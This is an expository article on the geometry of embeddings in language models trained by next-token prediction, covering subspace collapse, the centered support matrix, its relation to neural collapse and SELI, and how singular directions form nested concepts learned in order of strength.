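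The formula applies only once the model has learned the frequencies, so its value at R = 1 does not describe an early stage of training. Along the regularization path, A and B start out perfectly aligned because the best model does not encode the 3-to-1 ratios until λ falls below 1/6. As λ falls further, the model begins to distinguish A from B, and the cosine drops to a minimum of about 0.53 near λ = 0.06, then rises to 0.62 at λ = 0.01. High similarity between contexts with the same support set can therefore mean either that the model hasn't yet learned their frequencies or that the max-margin component has grown larger than the component that encodes them. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the predicted frequencies as well as the angle.

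In a real transformer, the representations of these contexts should never merge completely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely give different prompts different final hidden states, and that gradient-based training never makes two of them coincide. This is compatible with subspace collapse, which describes a limit. A trained model should show partial alignment, to a degree that depends on its loss, so a cosine of 0.8 between two contexts with the same support set is not evidence against the theory. This also makes the theory harder to refute, unless the researcher first works out what cosine to expect at the loss the model has reached.

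### How subspace collapse differs from other kinds of similarity

In image classification, part of neural collapse is that the representations of all images with the same label converge to a single vector, the mean of their class. Subspace collapse is much the same if every context has only one possible next token, with that token as the class. With larger support sets, the classes overlap. For example, context A is followed by "mat" three times and by "sofa" once, so it belongs to both classes.

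*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) treats every next token as a class and averages the embeddings of all the contexts that precede it. In the small corpus, the mean for "mat" is (3A + B)/4 and the mean for "sofa" is (A + 3B)/4. If the class "mat" collapsed completely, A and B would be identical, and the model could not fit their different next-token frequencies. Subspace collapse makes them parallel but not identical, so the model can fit those frequencies. The context "he unrolled the" would also belong to the class "mat", but its support set differs from A's, so the two have different limiting directions.

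Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that collapse by next token does not minimize the training loss. They report that Wu and Papyan found a correlation between this kind of collapse and validation loss in models trained on TinyStories for a few epochs. The two findings don't conflict, because those models are far from the end of training and the correlation is with validation loss rather than training loss.

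Two contexts can have the same support set but very different next-token distributions, as A and B do. Contexts with almost the same distribution can also have different support sets, and therefore different limiting directions. For example, suppose "mat" follows one context every time, but follows another 999 times out of 1,000, and "sofa" follows it once.

Contexts with identical next-token distributions are a simpler case. In the unconstrained features model, once W is given, each context embedding minimizes its own strictly convex objective, which depends only on the context's soft label and its share of the corpus. If two contexts match in both, their embeddings are identical at every λ, not just in the limit.

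*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for token embeddings. Tokens that occur in the same distribution of contexts receive the same embedding, or nearly the same if the prediction error isn't zero. If the error is small enough, tokens with meaningfully different distributions must keep separate embeddings. Mat and sofa, which occur after A and B in different proportions, can still align, because subspace collapse brings the directions of vectors together without requiring the distance between them to shrink. In the toy factorization, mat and sofa stay 1.48 apart while their cosine similarity rises to 0.77 at R = 10 and then towards 1.

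Contexts can have the same support set without having similar meanings. "The baby was sleeping in the" and "he parked his car in the" could have the same support set in a small corpus if "garden" and "shade" were the only words that followed either. Two paraphrases could have different support sets because one of them occurred only once. The theory predicts that the first pair aligns and the second doesn't. Where alignment does track meaning, it is because phrases with related meanings tend to have the same continuations. Other mechanisms can also group inputs by meaning. In synthetic experiments, Zhao and colleagues' *Structure Before Collapse* found that inputs with shared attributes clustered early in training even though each had its own label.

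### Two experiments with four-layer transformers

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions on two datasets small enough to compute the max-margin component directly. In both, every context is exactly five words long, and the model predicts only the next word.

The first, called Synthetic, is the handwritten dataset with 16 contexts and 30 words. It has 116 training pairs, and three different words follow each context. Its reported entropy is 1.6597 nats, but the entropy of a choice among three words is at most log 3, or about 1.10 nats, so either the entropy or the size of the support sets must be misreported. The error matters little for the angles, which depend on the support matrix, but it makes the reported loss gap harder to check.

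The second, Simplified TinyStories, is the small TinyStories dataset, with 104 words, roughly 400 distinct contexts and an entropy of 1.0166 nats. The researchers took the most frequent five-word contexts in TinyStories, such as "once upon a time," (the comma counts as the fifth word), and recorded every word that followed each one. They then replaced words in these contexts with synonyms to create new contexts with the same support sets. They generated the next-word frequencies by sampling repeatedly from each support set instead of taking them from the stories, so contexts with the same support set had different frequencies by chance. These differences are necessary because contexts with identical frequencies would align for the simpler reason given above.

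They trained a four-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings on each dataset. They used AdamW with a very small weight decay of 0.000001 and a learning rate that started at 0.0001 and fell in steps. Training continued until the loss was within about 0.0001 nats of the entropy.

The researchers compared the trained transformer's embeddings with two other sets. They obtained one by training the unconstrained features model on the same soft labels, and the other without training, by computing Lᵐᵐ from the support matrix with a convex solver and factoring it. For all three sets, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of contexts and between every pair of words, and plotted the results as heatmaps.

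The three heatmaps for Simplified TinyStories look much alike. Contexts with the same support set form bright blocks along the diagonal, where the cosine similarity is close to its maximum. For example, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" are aligned. They are about different children, but similar words are likely to follow each. The word embeddings group largely by grammar. The verbs go, eat, sing, wear and play have similar embeddings, as do the adjectives clever, fat, furry, lively and little.

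With three equally likely next words out of 104, an excess loss of 0.0001 corresponds to an R of about 12.7. At that R, the toy formula gives a cosine of 0.86 for contexts with reversed 3-to-1 odds. Most pairs in the dataset presumably have less strongly opposed frequencies, so their cosines should be higher. This is a rough estimate, because the relation between R and the cosine depends on the whole support matrix, but it suggests that the theory can account for bright blocks in a model that is far from the limit.

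Zhao and colleagues also tracked a similarity score during training, adapted from a measure for comparing images. The score is essentially the correlation between the entries of two cosine matrices. They report that it rose towards 1 on both datasets, for words and contexts, but show this only as curves. A correlation of 1 doesn't require the cosines to be equal. If the theory predicted cosines of 1 and 0, and the transformer produced 0.6 and 0.2 in the same places, the score would still be 1. A high score therefore shows which contexts are closer to each other than to the rest, but the heatmaps are better evidence that contexts with the same support set are nearly parallel.

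The same transformers recovered the frequencies, since the projection of their logits onto the data subspace approached Lⁱⁿ. This rules out the possibility that the contexts looked alike at the end of training because the models hadn't yet learned to tell them apart.

The researchers attribute the slower growth of the context embeddings to layer normalization. In the toy factorization, A and B become parallel by growing longer. If layer normalization fixes their length, they can become parallel only by moving closer together, which shrinks the difference that encodes the frequencies. It is unclear how the embeddings would then preserve the frequencies.

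Longer word embeddings can make up for this. Suppose we fix all context embeddings in the small corpus to the same length and look for the smallest word embeddings that give exact odds and a gap of at least R. The squared tangent of half the angle between A and B is then 0.78/R, compared with 0.95/R in the balanced factorization. At R = 10, the angle is 31 degrees instead of 34, so fixing the length hardly changes the rate of alignment. But as R grows, the model stores the frequencies in smaller and smaller differences between context embeddings, which longer and longer word embeddings amplify.

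These experiments show that a standard transformer, trained with an optimizer the theorems don't cover, can come close to the predicted geometry while fitting the frequencies. But the conditions are favourable in almost every respect. The vocabulary is smaller than the embedding dimension, contexts recur often, and the researchers chose the training time so that the loss would reach its bound.

The use of synonyms also makes it unclear whether shared wording or shared support sets caused the alignment. In the simulation with free embeddings, contexts have no words, yet those with identical support sets still aligned. Equal support sets are therefore sufficient for alignment in that model, but they may not be what aligned the contexts in the transformer. A more decisive test would give unrelated phrases the same support set and synonymous phrases different ones, then check which pairs align.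 Training a 12-layer transformer on 100 unaltered stories came closer to using ordinary text, but it didn't separate the two explanations either.

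## Predicting the geometry from the support matrix, and its relation to neural collapse

Under the theory, predicting the angles between contexts requires the max-margin component Lᵐᵐ, which takes a lot of computation to find. For the TinyStories dataset with about 100,000 distinct contexts, a solver would have to choose almost 13 million entries jointly. Zhao and colleagues propose skipping the optimization and using the centered support matrix S̃, the support matrix S with each column's mean subtracted.

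If k tokens follow a context, its column in S̃ has the entry 1 − k/V for each of them and −k/V for every other token. The in-support entries are therefore equal and exceed the rest by 1, so S̃ satisfies every constraint of the margin problem for any corpus. It solves the problem only if no other matrix satisfies the constraints with a smaller nuclear norm.

### A certificate of optimality

Zhao and colleagues give a test that uses only the singular value decomposition S̃ = UΣQᵀ. The matrix K = UQᵀ has the same patterns as S̃, but with every strength set to 1. If K is negative at every off-support entry, S̃ is the solution. They derive this from the dual of the semidefinite program, but it can also be proved directly.

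The largest singular value of K is 1, so the inner product of K with any matrix is at most that matrix's nuclear norm. For S̃ the two are equal. Now take any other matrix L that satisfies the constraints. In each column, L differs from S̃ by a constant, and some off-support entries may be lower still, wherever L has a gap larger than 1. The constant does not affect the inner product with K, because each column of K sums to zero. Lowering an entry where K is negative raises the inner product. So

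‖L‖\* ≥ ⟨K, L⟩ ≥ ⟨K, S̃⟩ = ‖S̃‖\*,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, and no L can do better than S̃.

In the corpus of twelve examples, S̃ has a single pattern, which is (½, ½, −½, −½) over the tokens mat, sofa, ran and slept, and (1, 1, −1)/√3 over the contexts A, B and C. Every entry of K is therefore 0.289 or −0.289, and all six off-support entries are negative. This confirms that the rank-one matrix with nuclear norm √3 is the max-margin component.

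If S̃ has the highest possible rank, V − 1, the test also works in reverse. A small decrease in one off-support entry then changes the nuclear norm at a rate equal to the matching entry of K, so if that entry of K is positive, widening the gap would reduce the norm.

### When the centered support matrix is not optimal

Zhao and colleagues found that S̃ solved the margin problem for many, but not all, of the support matrices they tried. They show two small examples, one that passes the test and one that fails it. In the failing example, S̃ still has nearly the same overall pattern as the matrix that a convex solver found. The same holds for Simplified TinyStories. The researchers conjecture that S̃ gives almost the same geometry in general, but they support this only by comparing heatmaps, without measuring the error.

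A failing case small enough to solve by hand shows how large the error can be. It uses the same four tokens, but only mat follows the first context, mat and sofa follow the second, mat and ran follow the third, and slept follows none of them. K is then +0.15 for slept in the mat-only context. The best matrix widens the gap between mat and slept in that context from 1 to 4/3 and leaves all other gaps at 1. This lowers the nuclear norm by only about 1 percent, from 2.658 to 2.633, but it changes the cosine similarity between the mat-only and mat-or-sofa contexts from 0.36 to 0.47. A matrix can therefore be nearly optimal and still give noticeably different angles.

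### Leaving out the square root

Given Lᵐᵐ, the Gram matrix of the context embeddings is the matrix square root (LᵐᵐᵀLᵐᵐ)^½. Computing this root takes as much work as a singular value decomposition, so Zhao and colleagues make another approximation by dropping the root and using S̃ᵀS̃ for the contexts and S̃S̃ᵀ for the words.

S̃ᵀS̃ contains the dot products between columns of logits, and the angles between these columns differ from those between the embeddings. S̃ᵀS̃ weights each pattern by the square of its singular value, while the embeddings' dot products weight it by the singular value itself, so using S̃ᵀS̃ as a shortcut exaggerates the strongest patterns. In the failing example, S̃ᵀS̃ gives a cosine of 0.58 between the mat-only and mat-or-sofa contexts, and its matrix square root gives 0.36. The cosine in the true solution is 0.47, so the first approximation is too high and the second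 is too low.

The advantage of the shortcut is that anyone can compute it by counting. If k tokens follow one context, k′ follow another and c tokens follow both, the predicted cosine is

(c − kk′/V) / √(k(1 − k/V) · k′(1 − k′/V)).

When both support sets are small compared with the vocabulary, this is close to c/√(kk′), which for sets of equal size is the fraction of tokens they share. The same holds for words, with the roles of tokens and contexts exchanged, so two words should have similar embeddings if they follow many of the same contexts.

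### All six pairs of four tokens

Both approximations are exact in the perfectly symmetric case, where every set of k tokens is the support set of exactly one context. The nonzero singular values are then all equal, so taking the square root only rescales the Gram matrix. K is also a multiple of S̃, so it is negative wherever S̃ is negative, and the certificate holds.

With four tokens and k = 2 there are six contexts, and the whole geometry fits in three dimensions:

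- the word embeddings of mat, sofa, ran and slept point toward (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), the corners of a regular tetrahedron;
- the context that mat and sofa follow points along (1, 0, 0), the one that ran and slept follow points along (−1, 0, 0), and the other four point both ways along the two remaining axes.

Any two word embeddings have cosine −1/3. Contexts that share one next token are perpendicular, and contexts that share none are opposite, with cosine −1. Each context embedding points in the direction of the sum of its two in-support word embeddings. Its cosine with these two is 0.58, and its cosine with the other two is −0.58. (The paper's general formula gives 0.87 and −0.29, but that formula is right only for k = 1. The in-support cosine should be √((V − k)/(k(V − 1))).)

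The four word embeddings here are equally spaced and as far apart as four vectors can be, because every pair of words shares the same number of contexts. Greater similarity between some words, such as the verbs in the TinyStories experiments, can arise only because the support sets of real text are uneven.

### The test on 100 unaltered stories

Zhao and colleagues tested the shortcut on the larger dataset, for which they could not compute Lᵐᵐ. They sampled 100 stories from TinyStories, split them into tokens from a vocabulary of 128, and trained a 12-layer transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings to predict the next token from the previous six. Unlike in the smaller datasets, they did not select or edit the contexts. They trained with AdamW until the loss was within about 0.001 nats of the entropy (0.3112 nats).

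For the comparison, they picked 10 support sets with more than two tokens each, and 10 contexts for each set. The cosine similarities between these 100 context embeddings are high where the support sets are identical, which shows as bright blocks, and low where the sets have no token in common, as S̃ᵀS̃ predicts. On a random sample of 1,000 token–context pairs, the similarity scores followed much the same pattern as in the smaller experiments.

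This is better evidence than the edited datasets provide, but it comes from contexts that are unusual in this corpus. An entropy of 0.31 nats corresponds to a choice among about 1.4 equally likely tokens, so most predictions involve almost no choice. The researchers selected contexts with three or more next tokens because larger support sets make the pattern easier to see. A vocabulary of 128 must also consist mostly of letters and short fragments, so six tokens probably cover only a word or two, and contexts with the same support set may often end in the same letters.

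The word embeddings showed no visible structure, and the researchers left them out of the figure. This need not count against the theory. If the tokens are short fragments that follow all kinds of contexts, their rows in S̃ may be close to the symmetric case, where the theory predicts no structure, but in that case the word embeddings would not test the theory much.

The experiments also cannot distinguish the shortcut from the full theory. Zhao and colleagues computed both for the two smaller datasets, and the similarity scores rose toward 1 for each. But an error such as predicting 0.58 instead of 0.47 would barely lower such correlations.

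### One rare token

Because S does not encode frequencies, a single occurrence of a token can change the predicted angles. If the token ran followed context B once in the small corpus, the support set of B would become {mat, sofa, ran}, and B's column in S̃ would change from (½, ½, −½, −½) to (¼, ¼, ¼, −¾). The columns for A and C would stay the same.

The counting formula now gives a cosine of 0.58 for A and B, down from 1. The certificate still holds, so S̃ is still exactly the max-margin component, and the formula's only error is that it omits the square root. Including the root gives a cosine of 0.31. The theory therefore predicts that adding one example moves two parallel vectors 72 degrees apart, however often B occurs.

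The effect is so large partly because the example is small. A stray token changes the cosine most when contexts have few continuations. In a large vocabulary, if one context has the same k next tokens as another plus one more, the counting formula gives a cosine of about √(k/(k + 1)), which is 0.82 for k = 2, 0.95 for k = 10 and 0.995 for k = 100.

These are limits, and finite training affects rare tokens differently. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the context's share of the corpus times q − p, where q is the model's probability for the token and p is its observed frequency in that context. As long as q is larger than p, gradient descent lowers the logit, just as it would for a token that never occurred. If *ran* follows B once in a thousand times and the model still gives it a probability of 1 percent, training lowers its logit along with that of *slept*. The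 two logits separate only when q for *ran* falls to about 0.001.

How the angle then changes depends on the gap between in-support and off-support logits. To isolate the effect of the rare token, suppose that mat and sofa are equally likely after both A and B, and that ran follows B once in a thousand times. If the model matches these frequencies and gives all off-support tokens the same gap, the balanced factorization yields the following angles:

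| Gap | Loss above the entropy (nats) | cos(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 8.3 | 0.0002 | 0.81 |
| 12.4 | 0.000003 | 0.62 |
| 24.9 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.45 |
| limit | 0 | 0.31 |

At a gap of 6.2, "ran" has the same probability after B as the tokens that never occurred. Most of the remaining change happens at losses that no practical training run would reach. If training stopped 0.0001 nats above the entropy, the cosine would be about 0.76, which is closer to the prediction without the rare token than to the prediction with it.

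This effect also appears in the convergence proof of Zhao and colleagues. They bound the excess loss by C exp(−R), where C is V exp(2‖Lⁱⁿ‖) and ‖Lⁱⁿ‖ is the largest singular value of the in-support component. A rare token makes this singular value large. In this example, the bound drops below 1 nat only when R exceeds about 11.5, whereas R = 1.4 is enough without the rare token.

### Do the zeros come from the language or the sample?

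Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that the zeros in S have both sources, so the balance between them affects how much we can learn about the language from the predicted angles.

Suppose two contexts have the same ten possible next tokens, all equally likely, and each context occurs five times in the corpus. On average, each has about 4.1 distinct next tokens in the sample, and they share about 1.7 of them. In a large vocabulary, the counting formula then predicts a cosine of roughly 0.41, even though the contexts have identical next-token distributions in the language itself. If each occurs 50 times, the predicted cosine is above 0.99. When contexts occur only a few times, the predicted geometry largely reflects which next tokens happened to appear in the sample.

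The support sets of Simplified TinyStories come from frequent contexts in the full corpus, so most of the zeros in its support matrix should reflect how the stories are written. But in the sample of 100 stories, most contexts occur too rarely to show all their possible continuations.

More data does not by itself remove the problem, because real next-token distributions have long tails. With enough text, almost any token will eventually follow a common context, if only through a quotation or a typing error. As a column of S fills with ones, the corresponding column of S̃ shrinks to zero, leaving no prediction for that context. The calculation above is an easier case because it assumes equally likely tokens, so the support set stops growing.

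The gradient calculation suggests a remedy in which a token counts as in-support only if its frequency exceeds the probability the model still gives to tokens that never occurred. The prediction would then depend on how far training has gone, and rare tokens would enter the support one by one as the loss falls. None of the experiments described so far tests such a threshold, and the theorems do not require one because they concern only the limit.

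### One next token per context

If every context has a single next token, the theory reduces to results on neural collapse from image classification. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho trained image classifiers on the same number of images per class, and continued well after the classifiers stopped making errors on the training data. The last-layer representations of each class converged to their mean, and the class means became equally long and maximally separated. The rows of the output matrix aligned with the class means, and the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

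Vectors of equal length with equal and maximal pairwise angles form a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). With V classes, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/(V − 1). The tetrahedron of word embeddings above is the ETF for V = 4. When each context has only one next token, the context embedding also points in the same direction as that token's word embedding.

This requires balanced labels, here meaning that each token follows the same number of distinct contexts. How often a context occurs doesn't matter, because S has one column per distinct context. A token that follows only one context therefore counts as rare, even if it does so a million times.

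Word frequencies in language are far from balanced. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) derives the geometry for classes of unequal size. It treats last-layer representations as free variables and assumes two class sizes, one shared by all the common classes and the other by all the rare ones. It proves that the max-margin logits are 1 − 1/V for the correct class and −1/V for every other class, whatever the two sizes are. These logits form the centered support matrix for one-hot labels, and the matrix's singular value decomposition gives the embeddings. Thrampoulidis and colleagues call the resulting geometry simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI).

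The logits do not depend on the imbalance, but the angles do, because common classes contribute more columns to the matrix. One of their examples has two classes with 50 examples each and two with 5 each. Its cosines work out as follows:

| Pair of classes | Word embeddings (output rows) | Context embeddings (class means) |
|---|---|---|
| both common | −0.46 | −0.19 |
| one common, one rare | −0.38 | −0.27 |
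| both rare | 0.08 | −0.65 |

In the balanced case, all six numbers would be −0.33. With imbalance, the word embeddings of the rare classes move closer together and their context embeddings move further apart. If the common classes had 5,000 examples each, the cosine between the two rare word embeddings would be 0.84. As the imbalance goes to infinity, these two word embeddings coincide, which Cong Fang and colleagues called minority collapse in 2021. In language, words with very few contexts should therefore have similar word embeddings even if they have nothing else in common.

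*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao et al.) applies SELI to more general imbalances as the best approximation available, since the proof covers only two class sizes. The certificate extends the result to any class sizes. Let n(z) be the number of contexts that token z follows. For a context followed by z, the entry of K for another token v is the (v, z) entry of the square root of T, where T is the pseudoinverse of S̃S̃ᵀ. The off-diagonal entries of T are all negative, equal to −1/(n(v) n(z) s), where s is the sum of 1/n over all tokens. We can therefore write T as a(I − B), where I is the identity matrix, a is a large enough number and B has no negative entries. The square root of T is √a (I − B/2 − B²/8 − …). Every power of B also has no negative entries, so the off-diagonal entries of the root are negative. The certificate therefore holds, and S̃ is exactly optimal.

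Imbalance also affects whether training with a positive penalty can reach the limiting geometry exactly. With balanced labels, the penalized model has the ETF geometry for any penalty small enough to leave the embeddings nonzero. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that with imbalanced labels, no positive penalty gives exactly the SELI geometry, which appears only as the penalty shrinks to zero.

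They tested the prediction by training a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on imbalanced versions of three image datasets. The network approached SELI considerably faster than it approached the ETF. But the match with SELI got worse as the imbalance increased, and was consistently better for the output rows than for the representations. The imbalance ratio is only 10 in the example with 50 and 5 examples, and the ratio between common and rare words is far larger, so the experiments give reason to expect slow convergence in language models.

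### Several labels per example

Images can also have several correct labels, such as "sky" and "cloud". Classifiers for such images often use the pick-all-label loss, which sums the cross-entropy over the correct labels. This corresponds to next-token prediction with equally frequent in-support tokens. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more general form of neural collapse in networks trained this way. The mean representations of single-label images form an ETF, and the mean representation of images with two labels is a scaled average of the two corresponding single-label means.

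Zhao and colleagues point out that this analysis requires an equal number of single-label images in each class. In language, every token would have to be the only continuation of the same number of contexts. Their own theory doesn't need this condition and also allows unequal frequencies within a support set.

A similar averaging rule does follow from the theory whenever S̃ is optimal. The context embeddings are then H = Σ^(−½)UᵀS̃, so the same linear map turns each column of S̃ into an embedding. The column for the support set {mat, sofa} is the sum of the columns for {mat} and {sofa}. In the limit, the embedding of a context with support set {mat, sofa} therefore points in the same direction as the sum of the embeddings of two contexts, one with support set {mat} and one with {sofa}. This holds even if the numbers of contexts are unequal, as long as S̃ remains optimal.

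In the preprint *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a different result for imbalanced and correlated labels. Plain averaging holds only in special cases, and otherwise the weights depend on how many examples each class has. The two results need not conflict, because Ma and colleagues analyze a fixed positive penalty, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues had already shown that with imbalance the geometry depends on the penalty. Ma and colleagues test their claims only on synthetic data, and their main theorem is a lower bound on the loss, which constrains the embeddings without giving their angles.

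The theorem also requires every contrast between labels to vary among images with the same number of labels. The small corpus violates this condition. If the only label pairs are {mat, sofa} and {ran, slept}, the contrast between mat and sofa is always zero because the two labels always appear together. (Ma and colleagues use this pattern as an example of failure, but they attribute the failure to the contrast between the two pairs, which in fact varies the most.) In language, words that can always replace each other would violate the condition, and the theory of subspace collapse makes its clearest predictions about such words.

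Mixup also produces labels with more than one nonzero entry. It trains a classifier on blends of two images, and each label divides its weight between the two classes in the same proportion as the blend. Every blend of a cat and a dog has the same support set, so the max-margin component would give them all a common direction, and the finite component would encode the proportions. This account fits mixup imperfectly, because a blend that is nearly all cat needs log-odds between cat and dog as large as those between cat and an off-support class. In 2024, Quinn Fisher, Haoming Meng and Vardan Papyan found that the representations of blended images were not simply weighted averages of the two class means.

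### Label smoothing and dense labels

All these geometries depend on labels with zeros. Label smoothing, a common modification of the training labels, removes the zeros by spreading a small share δ of each label's weight evenly over all V tokens. Finite logits can then bring the loss exactly to the entropy, as with any fully dense labels, and there is no margin problem. A vanishing penalty selects the smallest embeddings that produce these logits.

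With one-hot labels, smoothing changes only the length of the embeddings. For V = 4 and δ = 0.1, the correct token has a smoothed frequency of 0.925 and each other token has 0.025. Their logits differ by log 37, or about 3.6, so the centered logits are exactly log 37 times S̃. The embeddings have the same directions as in the ETF or SELI, but the model can reach them with finite weights.

If several tokens can follow a context, their frequencies also affect the directions. In the original small corpus, smoothing with δ = 0.1 turns the label of A into (0.7, 0.25, 0.025, 0.025) and the label of B into (0.25, 0.7, 0.025, 0.025). The cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.51 at the optimum, and longer training does not bring it closer to 1. Weaker smoothing raises this value, and more unequal odds between mat and sofa lower it.

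Smoothing also removes the jump caused by a rare token. If "ran" follows B once in a thousand occurrences, its smoothed frequency rises from 0.025 to 0.0259, and the angle between A and B barely changes. The same applies to a model trained on another model's full output probabilities, which are never zero. The support matrix then contains only ones, so it predicts nothing about the geometry, which depends only on the frequencies.

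## Singular directions as concepts and the order in which they are learned

The layers of the singular value decomposition S̃ = UΣQᵀ, which predict the angles between embeddings, may also have meanings. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each layer a concept. Concept k has a strength σₖ, a pattern uₖ over the tokens (column k of U) and a pattern cₖ over the contexts (column k of Q). A large positive entry in uₖ means the token is positively associated with the concept, a large negative entry means it is negatively associated, and an entry near zero means it is neutral.

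The entries of every uₖ add up to zero because the columns of S̃ do, so every concept contrasts two groups of words. The corpus of twelve examples has only one concept, which contrasts mat and sofa with ran and slept. Mat and sofa differ only in their frequencies, and that difference is not a concept in this sense.

The context side follows from the word side:

cₖ(j) = (1/σₖ) · Σ uₖ(z), where the sum runs over the tokens z that follow context j.

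Context A, for example, has the entry (½ + ½)/√3 ≈ 0.58, and C has −0.58.

A concept also has a direction in the embedding space. If the embeddings have the predicted form, this direction is given by the sum of the word embeddings weighted by uₖ, which equals the sum of the context embeddings weighted by cₖ. Researchers had long built similar axes by hand, averaging the embeddings of words they chose for each end.

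### Plants and animals

Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate the idea with a small dataset of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The subjects include dog, cat, trout, eagle, apple and tulip, and the attributes include "hunts in groups" and "uses sunlight for food". Each context is the part of the sentence before the subject. The centered support matrix has rank 6, so there are six concepts.

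The strongest concept separates animals from plants. On the word side, dog and shark have positive entries, while apple and tulip have negative ones. The attributes on the context side split the same way. The second concept separates mammals such as dog and cat from other animals such as trout and eagle on the word side. On the context side, it contrasts "stays warm-blooded" with "lives in water" among the animal attributes, and "grows roots" with "reproduces with pollen" among the plant attributes. Warm blood and roots are therefore on the same side of one direction, although they have no obvious connection.

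### Why single directions are hard to interpret

A slightly larger version of the toy corpus shows where such mixtures can come from. Suppose there are six contexts. One has the support set {mat, sofa}, one has {ran, slept}, and each of the four words is the only continuation of one more context. The centered support matrix then has three concepts:

| Concept | Singular value | mat | sofa | ran | slept |
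|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Concepts 2 and 3 have the same strength, so the decomposition isn't unique, even though these concepts look easy to interpret. The patterns (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) could replace them equally well. The first pattern groups mat with ran and sofa with slept, which makes no sense as a category. The exact tie is specific to this example, but when two singular values are merely close, a small change in the corpus can rotate their directions into each other.

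In larger datasets drawn from TinyStories and Wikipedia, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that most individual concepts have no recognizable meaning. They note that others have observed the same, and they link it to the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition isn't needed in the toy example, where three dimensions are enough for three contrasts. The concepts there are hard to interpret only because singular value decomposition doesn't necessarily produce the axes a person would choose.

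### Sign patterns as nested categories

Their remedy is to combine several concepts. Pick p of them and assign each a sign, plus or minus. This gives 2ᵖ possible sign patterns, and each pattern is a candidate category, with two rules:

- a word is a member if its entries in the chosen concepts have exactly the signs of the pattern;
- its typicality is the sum of the absolute values of those entries.

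The same rules apply to contexts. Geometrically, each pattern is an orthant, the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant.

In the six-context example, combining concept 1 with the meaningless pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) gives mat the signs (+, +), sofa (+, −), ran (−, +) and slept (−, −). The first sign separates furniture from verbs, and the second separates the words within each group. The second direction is confusing only if we expect its plus sign to mean the same thing in both groups.

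Adding a concept splits every existing category in two, so the categories are nested. In the organism dataset, the sign of concept 1 picks out the animals, the sign of concept 2 narrows them to mammals, and the sign of concept 4 narrows the mammals to felines. Zhao and Thrampoulidis skip concept 3 in this example. The signs are arbitrary because reversing both uₖ and cₖ leaves S̃ unchanged. This may be why animals are positive in one of their figures and negative in another.

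They found a similar hierarchy among verbs in TinyStories. A positive sign on both of the first two concepts identifies verbs. The sign of the third concept then separates past tense from present, and the sign of the fifth separates plain present-tense verbs from forms ending in -ing.

The membership rule treats an entry of 0.001 like an entry of 0.5, so it assigns even words that are nearly neutral to a concept to one side of it. The typicality score only partly corrects this. A word with entries 0.20 and 0.01 scores 0.21 and outranks a word with entries 0.10 and 0.10, even though the first word is nearly neutral to one of the two concepts.

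### Why strong directions come first under squared loss

Broad categories tend to have large singular values, because many tokens and contexts take part in the contrast. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that a model therefore learns them first. They prove a version of this for a simpler problem, in which W and H minimize

½‖S̃ − WH‖².

This is squared-error loss with the centered support matrix as its target. The factor ½ only changes the unit of time. If we represent each context as a one-hot input vector, the problem becomes a two-layer linear network. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the training of such networks exactly in 2013, and later used them to model how children acquire categories. Gauthier Gidel, Francis Bach and Simon Lacoste-Julien made part of the analysis rigorous in 2019.

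Suppose that W and H start out tiny and already aligned with the singular directions of S̃. Each direction then develops independently of the others. Let s be the strength of one direction in the product WH, divided equally between the two matrices, so that each contributes √s. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, s obeys

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

The factor σ − s is the remaining error. The factor s is there because the gradient for W is proportional to H and the gradient for H is proportional to W, so a direction that is weak in both matrices grows slowly at first. While s is much smaller than σ, it grows exponentially at the rate 2σ. The full solution is

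s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1) exp(−2σt)),

where s₀ = exp(−2δ) is the starting strength. The direction reaches half its final strength at about t = (δ + ½ log σ)/σ. For a very small start, δ is large and the time is close to δ/σ, which is inversely proportional to the singular value. As the starting strength shrinks to zero, and with time measured in units of δ, each direction jumps from nothing to its full strength at time 1/σ.

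In the six-context example with δ = 8, the contrast between furniture and verbs reaches half strength at t ≈ 4.8, and the contrasts within each group reach it at t = 8. At t = 6, the model has learned almost 99 percent of the first contrast and less than 2 percent of the others. The singular values differ by a factor of only 1.73, but the contrasts grow exponentially from a tiny start, so the model learns them in two separate stages.

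Alignment at initialization is a strong assumption, since real models start with random weights. Saxe and his colleagues conjectured that small random weights lead to much the same behavior. Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested this on a synthetic support matrix by training from both initializations at the same scale, and the curves were qualitatively similar.

### The order of learning under cross-entropy

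No one has proved the corresponding result for cross-entropy. Softmax couples the directions, because raising one token's probability lowers all the others. The singular values also never converge. Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on squared loss.

A further difficulty is the target. In the squared-loss problem they chose S̃ themselves, because cross-entropy eventually leads to embeddings that approximately factor it. They suggest that squared loss approximates cross-entropy when the logits are near zero, but near zero the frequencies still matter. A model with all logits at zero gives every token the probability 1/V, and the gradient pushes the logits of context j in the direction

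πⱼ(pⱼ − 1/V),

where πⱼ is the context's share of the corpus and pⱼ is its soft label. The early growth rates are thus the singular values of the centered frequency matrix, with each column weighted by how common its context is.

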